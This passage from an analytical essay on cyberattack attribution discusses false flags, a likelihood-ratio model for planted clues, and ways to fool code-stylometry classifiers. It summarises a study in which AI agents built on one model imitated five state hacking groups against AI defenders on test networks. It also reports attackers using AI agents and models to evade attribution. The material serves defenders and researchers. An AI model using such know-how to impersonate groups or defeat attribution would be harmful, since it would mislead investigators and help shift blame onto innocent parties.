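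The errors show that the author was not a native Russian speaker. Concluding that the Russian was a deliberate false flag requires a further inference, but a reasonable one, because programmers rarely have an innocent reason to write commands in a language they do not know.

Turla, a group with suspected links to Russia, used two spying tools called Neuron and Nautilus. The NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) concludes that both were very likely Iranian and that their owners almost certainly didn't know Turla was using them. Turla had broken into an Iranian group's systems and copied files, lists of victims, passwords and the code needed to build the tools. It also used that group's control servers to deliver its own malware. As a result, Computer Weekly reported, Turla's attacks appeared to come from Iran, even though the case involved no forged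 files.

Checking Neuron for contradictions would have revealed nothing, because it was a genuine Iranian tool. Records of who connected to it were more useful. On some victims' computers, someone had installed the tool from an address associated with Iranian groups, and Turla later connected to the same copy from its own infrastructure. Investigators also recovered a log from one victim showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for another Iranian backdoor. The NCSC inferred that Turla knew a good deal about the tools but lacked a full list of where the Iranians had installed them, which made cooperation between the two groups unlikely. The agency doesn't say that Turla wanted Iran to be blamed, and Turla may have mainly wanted the access.

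Attackers can also invent a culprit. The Cipher Brief recounts how hackers sabotaged the French television network TV5Monde in April 2015, calling themselves the CyberCaliphate and claiming to support Islamic State. The security company FireEye later found that the website where they had published stolen material shared a block of internet addresses with servers used by APT28, another name for Sofacy. The attackers could invent the persona with almost no effort, but they had to host its website somewhere.

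NotPetya was made to look like the work of ordinary criminals. In June 2017, it encrypted computers and demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim. But the encryption was irreversible, so not even the attackers could have restored the files (Fry and Rebo, 2020, *Justice Department Charges Six Russian GRU Officers*). Victims soon stop paying extortionists who can never restore their files. Attackers have continued to use this disguise. CyberScoop's *U.S. charges five Russian military members for destructive cyber ops, hack-and-leak campaigns* describes charges from 2024 over malware that imitated ransomware in attacks dating back to 2020.

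### What possible planting does to the likelihood ratio

A clue can appear in an attack by someone other than the suspect through coincidence or through planting. Let *a* be the chance that the suspect would leave the clue, *b* the chance that another attacker would leave it by coincidence, and *q* the chance that another attacker would plant it. Then:

P(clue, if someone else did it) = q + (1 − q) × b

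likelihood ratio = a ÷ (q + (1 − q) × b)

Since *a* is at most 1 and the denominator is at least *q*, the ratio is at most 1/*q*. If one in ten other attackers would plant the clue, it can multiply the odds that the suspect is responsible by at most 10, however closely it matches the suspect.

The table applies the formula to a clue that appears in 60% of the suspect's attacks and, by coincidence, in 1% of everyone else's, and assumes prior odds of 1 to 9. When *q* is 0.1, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 5.5, compared with 60 when *q* is 0.

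| Chance that another attacker plants the clue (*q*) | Upper limit (1/*q*) | Actual ratio | Probability that the suspect is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60 | 87% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 12% |

The possibility of planting barely changes the ratio when planting is much rarer than coincidence. When each has a probability of 0.01, the ratio is about half what it would be without planting. Once planting is more likely than coincidence, it has the larger effect on the ratio, and a closer or rarer match adds very little to the evidence.

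*q* is specific to one clue and one suspect, so it differs from the overall share of attackers who use false flags. If 20% of other attackers plant this kind of evidence and half of those frame this group, *q* is 0.1. If the 20% instead spread the blame evenly over 20 groups, *q* is 0.01. A well-documented group with many enemies is convenient to frame, so *q* should be higher for clues that point to it than for the same clues pointing to an obscure group.

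Nobody can measure *q* well. The Cipher Brief notes that a successful false flag does not look like one, so a count of exposed cases leaves out the best forgeries. Investigators can avoid false precision by working out how large *q* would have to be to change their conclusion. In the example, the suspect remains more likely than not to be responsible as long as *q* is below about 0.057, or roughly one in 18. Colleagues can then debate whether that many other attackers would have planted this clue.

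A classifier that scores clues by how often they appeared in past attacks omits *q*, because it estimates only *a*, from the suspect's files, and *b*, from everyone else's. Kaspersky's software had found the Rich header only in Lazarus files, so judged by past frequency alone it was a nearly perfect clue. If a classifier puts *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 1 in 10,000 for such a clue, the ratio is 6,000, and prior odds of 1 to 9 become a probability above 99.8%. Including a *q* of 0.1 lowers the ratio to 6 and the probability to 40%.

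More data of the same kind makes the error worse. Another million clean files without the header would lower the estimate of *b* further and raise the score, but would provide no evidence of whether someone might copy the header on purpose. A forger gains most by copying traits that are common in one group and absent elsewhere, because the classifier gives those traits the most weight.

Its designers can limit the damage by adding an estimate of *q* for each kind of clue, which caps that clue's weight. They should not multiply the capped ratios of several clues as if the clues were independent, because one decision to frame a group can produce all of the clues.

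### Checks on a suspicious clue

The most useful check is for internal consistency, because it can prove a forgery, not just make one plausible. The investigator works out what else must be true if the clue is genuine, then tests whether it is. For example, a program cannot be older than a library it needs, nobody can upload a file before building it, and a group that really wants a ransom needs some way to restore the files. The best tests examine details that the forger had little reason to think about, such as the startup code in the Olympic wiper.

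Software can do much of this work. A program could compare each sample's Rich header with the code in the file and withhold the similarity score when the two don't match. Investigators can ask a language model for other contradictions to look for, but they should run the tests with ordinary tools so that another investigator can repeat them and get the same result.

The more often forgeries fail a test, the more a clue that passes it strengthens the case against the suspect. Suppose genuine clues always pass, and the test catches 80% of forgeries. In the earlier example with *q* at 0.1, the chance that another attacker produces the clue and passes the test is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029. The ratio rises from 5.5 to about 21, and the probability from 38% to 70%. A test that catches only 10% of forgeries would barely change either figure.

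Tests also become less useful once attackers know about them. Kaspersky's *Wave your false flags!* warns that attackers read threat reports closely and learn researchers' methods from them. Check Point Research's *New Strain of Olympic Destroyer Droppers* (2018) found signs that the group behind the Olympic attack knew the studies of its earlier work and was making its new malware harder to attribute. A forger who has read Kaspersky's post on the Rich header can build the next wiper with the right version of Visual Studio. That takes more effort than copying a few bytes, but a government agency can easily do it.

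How hard an indicator is to forge therefore helps in estimating *q*. The value should be high for a persona or a string, since any attacker can produce one, and lower for private code or another group's servers, since few attackers could get them. The Turla case shows, though, that a capable group will sometimes make the effort.

Investigators should also establish whether the attacker could have obtained a file containing the clue before the attack. Such a file may have been available long before anyone wrote about the clue. Few analysts had studied the Rich header closely by 2018, but Sandworm needed only a Lazarus sample to copy its header. A trait found only in samples that investigators have kept private is much harder to plant, so a company that holds such samples has good reason not to publish every trait it uses to recognise a group.

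The last check is to ask who gains from the attack and who gains from the false accusation. This helped in 2018, since North Korea had little reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. But an article in Small Wars Journal argues that false flags have made the question unreliable. A government can imitate one side of an existing conflict and attack the other, so that the framed party has an obvious motive. Investigators therefore have good reason to re-examine a clue when the suspect lacks a motive, but an obvious motive is only weak evidence that the clue is genuine. They need to weigh broader political and intelligence evidence separately.

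### Suspicion that explains away everything

An investigator who suspects that any clue may be planted could talk himself out of any conclusion. If a clue fits the suspect, a forger may have chosen it for that reason, and if it doesn't fit, the suspect may have planted it to hide his identity. This doubt can also help guilty governments. Talos worries that a country could deny a correct accusation by pointing to security companies' earlier public mistakes.

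Even with *q* at 0.1, the clue in the example multiplies the odds that the suspect is responsible by 5.5. It would stop counting against the suspect only if about 60% of other attackers were willing to plant that particular clue. Anyone who dismisses the clue entirely is assuming a figure about that high and should have to defend it. Investigators should also choose *q* before they know whom a clue implicates, and use the same value for allies and rivals when the circumstances are similar.

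A claim that an indicator is a false flag needs its own evidence. Recorded Future's *North Korea Targeted South Korean Cryptocurrency Users and Exchange* examined a Lazarus campaign from late 2017 in which some function names were Chinese words in Latin letters. Two of them, meaning "decode" and "key", fit what their functions did, but a third, meaning "factor" or "money", did not. The company considered a false flag, but also that the word was obscure slang, that Lazarus had bought the code from a Chinese supplier, or that the developer's Chinese was poor. One odd word is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The header of the Olympic wiper, by contrast, listed parts that the file did not contain, which has no plausible innocent explanation.

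Even a proven forgery could in theory be a double bluff, in which Lazarus planted a clumsy copy of its own header so that investigators would clear the group. Kaspersky considered this unlikely. The trick would have worked only if researchers were skilled enough to find the header and expose it as a fake, and attackers can't easily judge their skill. If Lazarus was much less likely than other attackers to forge a Lazarus header, the forgery is evidence that Lazarus wasn't behind the attack.

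The objection is strongest against easily faked clues that point to famous groups. A Russian word, a published file name or a claim of responsibility by a well-known group has a high *q* and a ratio close to 1, and careful reasoning cannot make it strong evidence. Investigators who have found nothing better should leave the attack unattributed.

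## Judging whether a group's methods were imitated

Investigators who distrust the strings and addresses in a case can look instead at the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Investigators have long considered these harder to fake than indicators. The Pyramid of Pain, a 2013 model that Saha and colleagues cite, ranks evidence by how hard it is for an attacker to change, with TTPs at the top. A group can rent a new server in minutes, but it may have to retrain people and rebuild tools to change how it works.

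*Adversary Brains* (Evron, 2026) gives the example of APT1, a Chinese group that the security company Mandiant exposed in 2013. Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators, and within about three months the group had abandoned most of the infrastructure they described. The group's malware fetched web pages and read commands hidden in them, and had done so through more than six years of new versions.

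The pyramid measures how hard it is for a group to change its own methods, not how hard it is for someone else to copy them. After 2013, a competent programmer could have read Mandiant's report and written malware that fetched its commands the same way. A stable method helps investigators link a group's attacks to one another, but it does little to stop an outsider from framing the group.

### What public profiles give an imitator

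Since ATT&CK's profiles are public, an imitator can read the same profiles as the investigator. Many of the techniques they list are also too common to identify a group. Saha and colleagues found malicious email attachments in 72 of the 152 group profiles and PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, in 69. Yet Rani and colleagues give phishing and PowerShell as examples of specific TTPs that can act as a group's signature.

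Combinations of techniques look more distinctive. *To Change Or To Stick* (2024) searched the records of several groups for techniques that appear together more often than chance would predict, and 445 of the 590 combinations it found were unique. Saha and colleagues compared whole profiles and found that two groups share, on average, 7% of the techniques that either uses, while the most similar pair shares 55%.

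These figures may exaggerate the differences between groups. Two groups may look different only because researchers have described different parts of their work. Half of the groups have 14 or fewer techniques on record, while Lazarus has 92, and ATT&CK links 388 of its 839 techniques to no group.

An imitator who copies a group's whole profile also copies the combinations of methods in it. Until recently, this took a skilled team. Red teams, which attack an organisation's network at its request to test it, have imitated known groups for years, and MITRE publishes detailed plans for doing so. AI agents can now do much of that work.

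### Five groups imitated by one model

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, play five groups. These were APT28 and Sandworm, which belong to different units of the GRU; APT29, which works for Russia's foreign intelligence service; APT41, a Chinese group that both spies and steals for profit; and Lazarus. The researchers wrote a description of each group based on its ATT&CK page. On each network, all five agents received the same task and used the same harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent.

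The attacks took place on two practice networks. One modelled a technology company with about 20 computers, where several security and network tools still had default passwords. The other modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 computers in segments separated by firewalls. An AI defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker started, and both then worked for about five and a half hours. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. The researchers ran each combination of five groups, two networks and two defenders once, for a total of 20 runs.

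The attackers broke into the company network in all ten runs and took full control of between 2 and 12 computers. On the segmented network, only one attacker took over any machines, and it did so after the defender's session had ended.

After each run, the researchers had the same model read the logs and list the techniques the attacker used, and a person checked the list against the logs. They compared the techniques from the company network with each group's official ATT&CK profile. They also counted techniques that ATT&CK connects to a group only through software the group uses, which makes the profiles longer and matches more likely.

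| Group imitated | Techniques the agent used | Techniques also in the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The agents began all 20 runs by scanning for targets, looking for network services and guessing passwords, whichever group they were assigned to imitate. They rarely got much further on the segmented network, so their behaviour there showed little sign of the assigned group.

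On the company network, Balassone and colleagues saw differences at later stages. They name one typical behaviour for each of three groups: logging in with stolen password hashes for APT28, tricking the central login server into handing over its credentials for APT29, and capturing passwords as users log in for APT41. But in their run summaries, none of these behaviours was exclusive to one group. The agents playing APT41, Sandworm and Lazarus also logged in with stolen hashes, the Sandworm agent also tricked the login server, and an APT28 agent also captured passwords.

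In eight of the ten company runs, the attackers took over the defenders' remote-management tool and sent commands through it. No group's profile includes this behaviour. However, the tool still had its default password, so the agents may all have used it because they had the same opening.

The imitations lacked four methods that real groups often use. None of the agents got in through phishing, although one sent phishing emails on the segmented network. The researchers also saw no custom malware, encrypted control channels or anti-forensics (attempts to remove or falsify traces). The experiment's design may partly explain this. The researchers gave the agents a starting point and a list of networks to attack, and the company network had preset passwords, so the agents hardly needed phishing there.

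Custom malware is the most serious omission, because far more groups in ATT&CK have unique software than a unique technique. An investigator who found Lazarus's techniques throughout a network but none of its malware would have good reason to doubt that Lazarus was there. The agents were also noisy. APT29 is known for staying hidden for months, but in one run the agent imitating it set off an alert by guessing passwords.

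### Does the match point to one group?

Balassone and colleagues conclude that observers could plausibly mistake their agents for the real groups, but their precision figures do not establish this. Precision is the share of the attacker's techniques that appear in one group's profile. It does not measure whether the techniques fit that group better than they fit others, which is what attribution depends on.

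In an invented example, an investigator finds 40 techniques in an attack. Group A's profile contains 30 of them, a precision of 75%, and group B's contains 28, or 70%.

| Where the technique appears | Number |
|---|---|
| In both profiles | 24 |
| Only in A's profile | 6 |
| Only in B's profile | 4 |
| In neither profile | 6 |

If both groups use the 24 shared techniques about equally often, those techniques do not help the investigator choose between them. The case for A over B consists of six techniques against four. Assume that a group is three times as likely to use a technique in its profile as one outside it. Each of the six then multiplies the odds of A over B by 3, and each of the four divides them by 3:

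likelihood ratio for A over B = 3⁶ ÷ 3⁴ = 9

A ratio of 9 is useful evidence, but the calculation assumes that the techniques are independent, and many are not. Saha and colleagues found that almost all the groups that send phishing links are also recorded as relying on victims to click malicious links, which is nearly the same fact recorded twice. If two of A's six techniques duplicate others in this way, the count becomes four against four and the ratio falls to 1.

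Extraction errors can have the same effect. Removing one wrongly identified technique from A's six would cut the ratio from 9 to 3. In the sandbox test described earlier, the models' F1 score for recognising techniques was only about 0.7, so a list of 40 would probably contain several mistakes. The calculation also leaves out every group other than A and B, and the techniques in each profile that the attacker did not use.

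Balassone and colleagues scored each agent only against the group it was imitating. By a rough count from their appendix, about three quarters of the techniques that linked one agent to APT28 are also in their list for APT29, so much of the evidence for APT28 would have supported APT29 as well.

A control run with an agent that had no group to imitate would also have helped. If that agent had matched APT28 at around 70% too, the description of APT28 would not have measurably increased the resemblance. The paper also describes no blinding. If the model and the person who listed the techniques had access to the name of the imitated group, their labels may have been biased towards that group's profile.

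A stronger test would give the unlabelled traces to analysts or an attribution system and ask them to name any known group or none. The imitation would have worked if they named the imitated group much more often for the imitating agent's traces than for the control agent's.

### Passing as one group or looking like every other attacker

Balassone and colleagues argue both that an AI attacker can pass as a group of its choice (imitation) and that AI attackers all look alike (convergence), two claims that are easy to confuse. They warn that false flags will become trivially easy, but they also write that defenders cannot tell the paper's agents apart "not because the emulation is too good, but because it is too generic".

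They reconcile the claims by separating the stages of the attack, since the agents all began in the same way and diverged later. That is possible, but it means a successful imitation depends on the later stages, where the supposedly typical behaviours appeared under several groups' names.

The formula for planted clues shows how imitation and convergence weaken the evidence in different ways. Here the clue is a close match with the suspect's profile, and *a* is the chance that the suspect would produce it. Imitation raises *q*, the chance that another attacker would produce the match on purpose, and convergence raises *b*, the chance of a coincidence. The values are again invented.

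| Situation | *a* | *b* | *q* | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers work in distinct ways | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 12 |
| One in ten others imitates the suspect | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Other attackers converge | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The suspect converges with them | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

With these values, convergence does more damage than imitation, even though nobody is trying to deceive. It does not direct suspicion at any particular group, and an investigator who understands it should name nobody. But a classifier trained on older attacks would still use the old value of *b*, and might repeatedly attribute AI-run attacks to whichever group's profile happens to resemble the behavior of a popular agent.

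It is uncertain how far either claim applies beyond this experiment. All the agents used Opus 4.6, and all the main runs used one harness, so the shared habits could come from the model or the harness. In a preliminary test on a second harness, the agents reproduced distinctive signatures for APT28 and APT29 with similar precision, but the researchers have not yet repeated the test for the other three groups. Attackers who use different models and tools may look less alike. A newer model told to stay hidden might also imitate a group better than these agents did.

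### How attackers used AI in 2026

In February 2026, CyberScoop reported that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, thought state hackers were often still testing where in an attack AI helped more than it hindered. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift towards industrial-scale use of generative models.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes how several state-linked groups used AI. Basin Castle, which Google links to China, used language models to profile targets, write and translate phishing messages, and create obfuscated custom malware. Iran's APT42 used them to find target email addresses and adapt its cover stories to local languages. APT24, also linked to China, used Google's Gemini at every stage of its attacks. A North Korean group used AI to support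 cryptocurrency theft.

*Synthetic APTs* found that phishing and custom malware were among the elements missing from its experiment. Attackers already produce both with AI, so investigators can't reliably identify an imitator by their absence. But writing new malware is still easier than reproducing a particular group's private tools, and an investigator who has samples of those tools can check whether the malware matches them.

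In November, Google reported what it believes was the first attack that AI ran entirely without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compared software before and after security updates, worked out which flaw each update had fixed, and exploited it automatically. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because the code contained Russian-language comments. It named no group or state, which was sensible because such comments are among the easiest clues to forge.

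Google also saw attackers use two openly available attack frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Convergence is therefore plausible outside the laboratory, because unrelated attackers who download the same framework are likely to share some of its methods, just as they already share common hacking tools.

Skill and scale have become weaker signs of a state sponsor. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) covers a September report in which Anthropic described cases including a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. According to SecurityWeek, the group TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. Two of TeamPCP's malware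 programs are now publicly available, and Google expects others to imitate the group's methods.

By December, the FBI was warning that hackers were using AI agents to automate attacks on governments, police and critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*, 2026). In all of these accounts, attackers use AI to gain speed, reach or skill, and none describes an agent posing as a particular rival group. That is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because investigators would have attributed a successful imitation to the group being imitated.

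### Rare procedures, order and aims

Investigators can make imitation harder by examining the specific ways attackers carry out techniques, which ATT&CK calls "procedures". For example, one procedure for the technique of stealing stored passwords is to run a particular program with unusual settings. Two groups whose profiles list the same technique may carry it out quite differently.

Rare behaviour should also count for more than common behaviour. A simple weight does this:

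weight = −log₂(share of groups that use the technique)

A technique used by 79 of 152 groups gets a weight of 0.9, and one used by a single group gets 7.2, so the rare technique counts about eight times as much. However, the recorded share of groups using each technique has to be realistic. Saha and colleagues note that APT28 is the only group listed in ATT&CK as flooding a network to make it unavailable, which is a fairly common kind of attack. APT12 is also the only group listed as using the answers to domain-name lookups to calculate where to send its malware's traffic, but that technique does look unusual.

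Imitators can copy a rare procedure once a report has described it, so the investigator should limit the procedure's weight to 1/*q*, as explained in the previous section.

The order of steps contains information that a list of techniques leaves out. *Chasing the Shadows* (2024) reports that 27 of the 201 techniques in the version of ATT&CK it used belong to more than one tactic, so a technique's name does not always show what the attacker was trying to achieve. Evron tested the value of order on simulated host-days, each covering one computer's activity over one day. A rule that looked for two common events in any order matched all 6,000 host-days. In a separate set of 6,000, a rule that required three common account changes, in order and by the same user, matched five.

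Timing can also expose an imitator. The agent playing Lazarus took over eight computers and the company's central login system within 84 minutes, while real espionage groups may wait weeks between steps. An imitator could slow the agent down, but it would then have to avoid detection for longer and wait longer to achieve its own goals. Investigators cannot clear a suspected group based on speed alone, because the real group may have started using AI agents too.

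Targets and aims are harder to copy than techniques, because an imitator has to attack victims that the framed group would want to attack. *Synthetic APTs* could not test this, since all five agents had the same task on each network. Sandworm is known for destroying data, but the agent imitating it destroyed none, so an investigator would want to know why Sandworm had broken in. Lazarus often steals money, so an attack in its style that ignores an accessible cryptocurrency wallet deserves closer scrutiny.

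These checks work best when the imitator's real aim differs from the framed group's. If both want the same secrets from the same ministry, the choice of victim fits both.

### Signatures that remain hypotheses

Most descriptions of how a group works are in reports that analysts reread and reinterpret for each case. Evron proposes turning these descriptions into signatures that software can test continuously against new data. Each signature, which Evron calls an "adversary brain", is a hypothesis about how a group or campaign operates.

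A signature lists observable things, such as programs, accounts and domains, and the links between them, such as one program starting another. Its author marks each link as required or supporting and estimates how soon the attacker is likely to change it. The signature matches when all the required links are present and the supporting links that are present have enough combined weight. If the investigators' sensors cannot detect a required link, the software suspends the signature instead of rejecting it. The software is designed to treat a hypothesis as weaker when evidence contradicts it, but not when evidence is missing.

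The design borrows from Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method developed at the CIA. An analyst checks several explanations against the same evidence and gives most weight to evidence that rules explanations out. The method's creator warned that more than seven explanations may be unmanageable for a person, but Evron wants software to handle thousands. Testing an attack against every signature at once would provide the comparison across groups that *Synthetic APTs* lacks. But Evron has not worked out how to compare scores between signatures that use different matching methods.

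The format deliberately has no field for attribution, because a system that searched for evidence on the assumption that Lazarus was responsible could simply confirm that assumption. Under Evron's rules, the software reports that a known pattern has appeared, and a person decides whether to connect it to an organisation. A forger can still imitate the pattern, but the software's report does not automatically lead to an accusation.

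Evron's weights suit detection better than attribution because they depend on how rarely something appears in a defender's ordinary traffic, not on how rarely other attackers produce it. Mimikatz, the password-stealing program, should be rare in most offices, so finding it is strong evidence of an intrusion. But 46 groups have used it, so finding it does little to identify the intruder.

Tests of the design are limited and mostly used synthetic data. In 100 runs, with indicators changed in all but the first, a signature based on behaviour matched every time, while one based on the original indicator matched only the first time. However, signatures with a single link can be unreliable. One for SUNBURST, the backdoor that attackers hid in SolarWinds' software in 2020, matched 594 of 6,000 simulated host-days of background activity. That number depends on how often the simulation made the legitimate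 software behave similarly.

Evron also tried one attack from a public collection of staged attacks. The signature and a conventional detection rule both caught it and ignored seven other techniques. When the wording of the attacker's command changed, the signature still caught the attack and the rule missed it, but Evron acknowledges that a rule based on a different trace would have caught it too.

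To see how long attackers keep their habits, Evron built 25 signatures from early reports on six groups and looked for the signatures' required links in later reports. Evron could make 23 of the 47 judgements. In nine of these the habit had persisted, and in four the group had replaced it. The other ten did not count either way, mostly because analysts had learned more or reinterpreted earlier findings. The replaced links included two that Evron had expected to last, both in the methods of the criminal group Scattered Spider.

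None of these tests gives a detection or false-alarm rate on a real network, and none involves imitation. An attacker who wants to frame a group will supply every link that its signature requires, rather than change indicators to avoid a match. Evron recognises that attackers can plant misleading patterns in reports and therefore treats new signatures as unconfirmed until they have matched real activity. But confirming that a pattern occurs does not show who produced it. Evron also wants defenders to share signatures in repositories, and an imitator could learn from a public signature exactly which links are required.

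An imitator who relies on public information can deliberately copy only a group's published traits, so investigators can compare a new attack separately with these traits and with the unpublished ones. Suppose the group's past attacks usually show about 70% of the traits in each set. If the new attack shows 75% of the published traits but only 10% of the unpublished ones, imitation is a much better explanation than a change of habits, which would probably have affected both sets. The comparison is meaningful only if there are enough unpublished traits, and it would fail against an imitator who had broken into the group's own systems, as Turla did with its Iranian victims.

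## Judging a match in coding style

Malware can also carry its programmer's habits, such as preferring a particular kind of loop or always using the same library functions. Authorship attribution software learns these habits from code by known programmers and looks for them in code by an unknown one. A match points to a programmer, who may not be the operator or sponsor of the attack, because programmers sell and share their tools. Experiments since 2018 have shown that programmers can disguise their style and can often copy someone else's, although Rani and colleagues rate malware code as highly resistant to manipulation.

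### How software recognises a programmer

*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) divides the clues in source code into layout, vocabulary and syntax. Layout includes indentation, brackets and the form of comments. Vocabulary means the words and symbols, such as keywords and variable names. To examine syntax, attribution software turns the program into a tree that shows how its statements fit inside one another. Layout is the easiest to change. A classifier that used layout alone identified 27.5% of 204 programmers, but only 4.5% after the researchers ran the code through a standard formatting tool.

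The software turns a file into a long list of numbers by counting how often each feature occurs. A classifier trained on files by known authors then gives each author a score for the new file and picks the one with the highest score. Quiring's team rebuilt a well-known method by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues that uses vocabulary and syntax, and the rebuilt version picked the right author out of 204 in 90% of cases.

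Investigators of a cyberattack usually have only the compiled program, or binary. Compilation discards comments, layout and most variable names. It keeps the calls to library functions, fixed pieces of text, the machine instructions and the control flow, which is the order in which parts of the program can run. A decompiler can also reconstruct an approximate source text. *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification* (Meng, Miller and Jha, 2018) describes a classifier for binaries, also by Caliskan-Islam's team, that identified 96% of 100 authors when the compiler had not optimised the programs, and slightly fewer when it had. Meng, Miller and Jha's own copy of the classifier, tested on newer 64-bit programs, identified 82%.

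All these figures come from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone works alone on the same problems, so differences between two solutions reflect the programmers rather than the task. Accuracy on real malware is probably lower. Several people may have written it, parts may be copied from other programs, and attackers often compress or encrypt the result, so analysts have to unpack it first.

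### Avoiding recognition and imitating someone else

A programmer can alter his style to make the software attribute his code to someone else, no matter whom (evasion), or to a particular person he has chosen (imitation).

Quiring and colleagues automated both. Their program rewrites source code in small steps, such as replacing one kind of loop with another, without changing what the code does. It checks the classifier's scores as it goes and further explores the sequences of changes that bring the classifier closest to the answer the attacker wants. The program requires access to the scores but not to the classifier's inner workings.

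Evasion succeeded in 99% of cases against each of two classifiers. To test imitation, the researchers took 20 programmers and tried to get each one's code attributed to each of the others. With two samples of the victim's code, they succeeded in 77% of attempts against one classifier and 81% against the other. Without samples, they succeeded in 71% and 69%, respectively. Most imitations affected no more than ten lines, in files that averaged 74, and the altered programs still passed the contest's tests. Fifteen students and professionals tried to tell altered files from originals and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

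People can imitate another programmer's style by hand. In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno, 2018), 28 programmers with no training in forgery studied two authors' code, then rewrote a program by one in the style of the other. The classifier attributed their final versions to the imitated author in 70% of attempts and failed to identify the original author in 80%. Most of the programmers renamed variables, copied lines from the imitated author's other programs and added the libraries that author used, but hardly any changed the underlying algorithm.

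Binaries were harder to forge. Meng, Miller and Jha altered finished programs without touching the source code, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier. On average, evasion succeeded in 96% of attempts and imitation in 46%. The success rate for imitation fell from 88% when the classifier was trained on five authors to 14% when it was trained on 100, because the forged program has to resemble the victim's work more than anyone else's. All the failed evasions and about a third of the failed imitations occurred because the researchers had no way to alter control flow or the structure of the decompiled source.

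The real author of a piece of malware has the source code, so he can restructure the program before compiling it, but some of his changes will not survive compilation. Two equivalent loops often compile to the same instructions, so the compiler may remove both the author's own habits and those he imitates. None of the three experiments tested a classifier on binaries compiled from altered source code, although altering the source is what an attacker would be most likely to do.

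### Language models as judges and as programmers

A language model can compare two styles without training on either author's code. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of programs to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked whether the same person had written both programs. With its best prompt, each model was right about 89% of the time. The researchers then altered one program in each pair, using Quiring's method and a newer one called RoPGen. The table shows GPT-4o's errors per 100 pairs with three prompts, before and after the changes made with Quiring's method.

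| Prompt | Same author missed, original code | Same author missed, evasion | False match, original code | False match, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16 | 68 | 8 | 12 |
| Detailed | 21 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| Most detailed | 6 | 44 | 24 | 25 |

Evasion worked well, but imitation added at most five false matches per 100, and none for Gemini. Choi and colleagues call the models' resistance promising, which is fair for imitation but not for evasion. The resistance to imitation may not last, because both methods of altering code came from research on older classifiers, and an attacker who practised on GPT-4o itself might do better.

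Language models can also rewrite code to disguise its author. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven language models as classifiers. They then had GPT-4 make 28 kinds of change, one at a time, to 4,072 programs that at least one classifier had attributed correctly. Only 42% of the rewritten programs still worked. Of those with exactly the requested change, 16% to 57% fooled the classifier, depending on the model.

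A real attacker could probably do better by combining several changes and discarding versions that don't work. Today's models are also much better at programming than GPT-4 and should break fewer programs. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, likewise found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble keeping programs intact, and that detailed, structured instructions mattered a great deal.

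Both experiments tested evasion, so they don't show that language models make it easier to imitate a chosen programmer. The models probably do, since Quiring's software needed at most two samples of the victim's code, and anyone can now give a model two samples and ask for another program in the same style. Nobody has yet measured how often the result would fool a good classifier.

Code that a model writes from scratch has its own style. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* used 32,000 C programs from eight models, and its classifier could tell two models' programs apart 97.6% of the time. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) makes a similar case for JavaScript. But recognising the model does not identify the person who used it. If several groups generate their malware with the same model, their programs may become alike, just as the methods of AI-run attacks can,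 and a classifier could wrongly attribute all of them to one group.

### Current malware attribution

In *LCC-LLM*, Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026) use "malware attribution" for tasks such as naming a malware family (a set of programs with a common code base), rather than for identifying who wrote the code. They decompiled about 34,000 Windows programs and used part of this collection to train a language model that analyses malware and writes reports. A family name often does little to identify the attacker. For example, AsyncRAT, the most common remote-control tool in their collection, is open source, so anyone can use it.

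In the test, the model never gave the malware family's exact name. It usually answered with the word "classification", but its answers still scored 0.655 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, where 1 means identical. When it matched malware to ATT&CK techniques, it scored 0.761 for similarity, but its F1 score for the exact techniques was only 0.426. An analyst could easily mistake a report with such errors for a competent one.

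The researchers reported no test against deliberate deception, and the way they labelled their samples could make deception easier. They took family names from threat intelligence services and from other files with the same import hash, a fingerprint of the outside functions a program uses. Because attackers choose which functions their malware imports, they could in principle reproduce another family's import hash so that their malware would be given that family's label.

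### Defences and their limits

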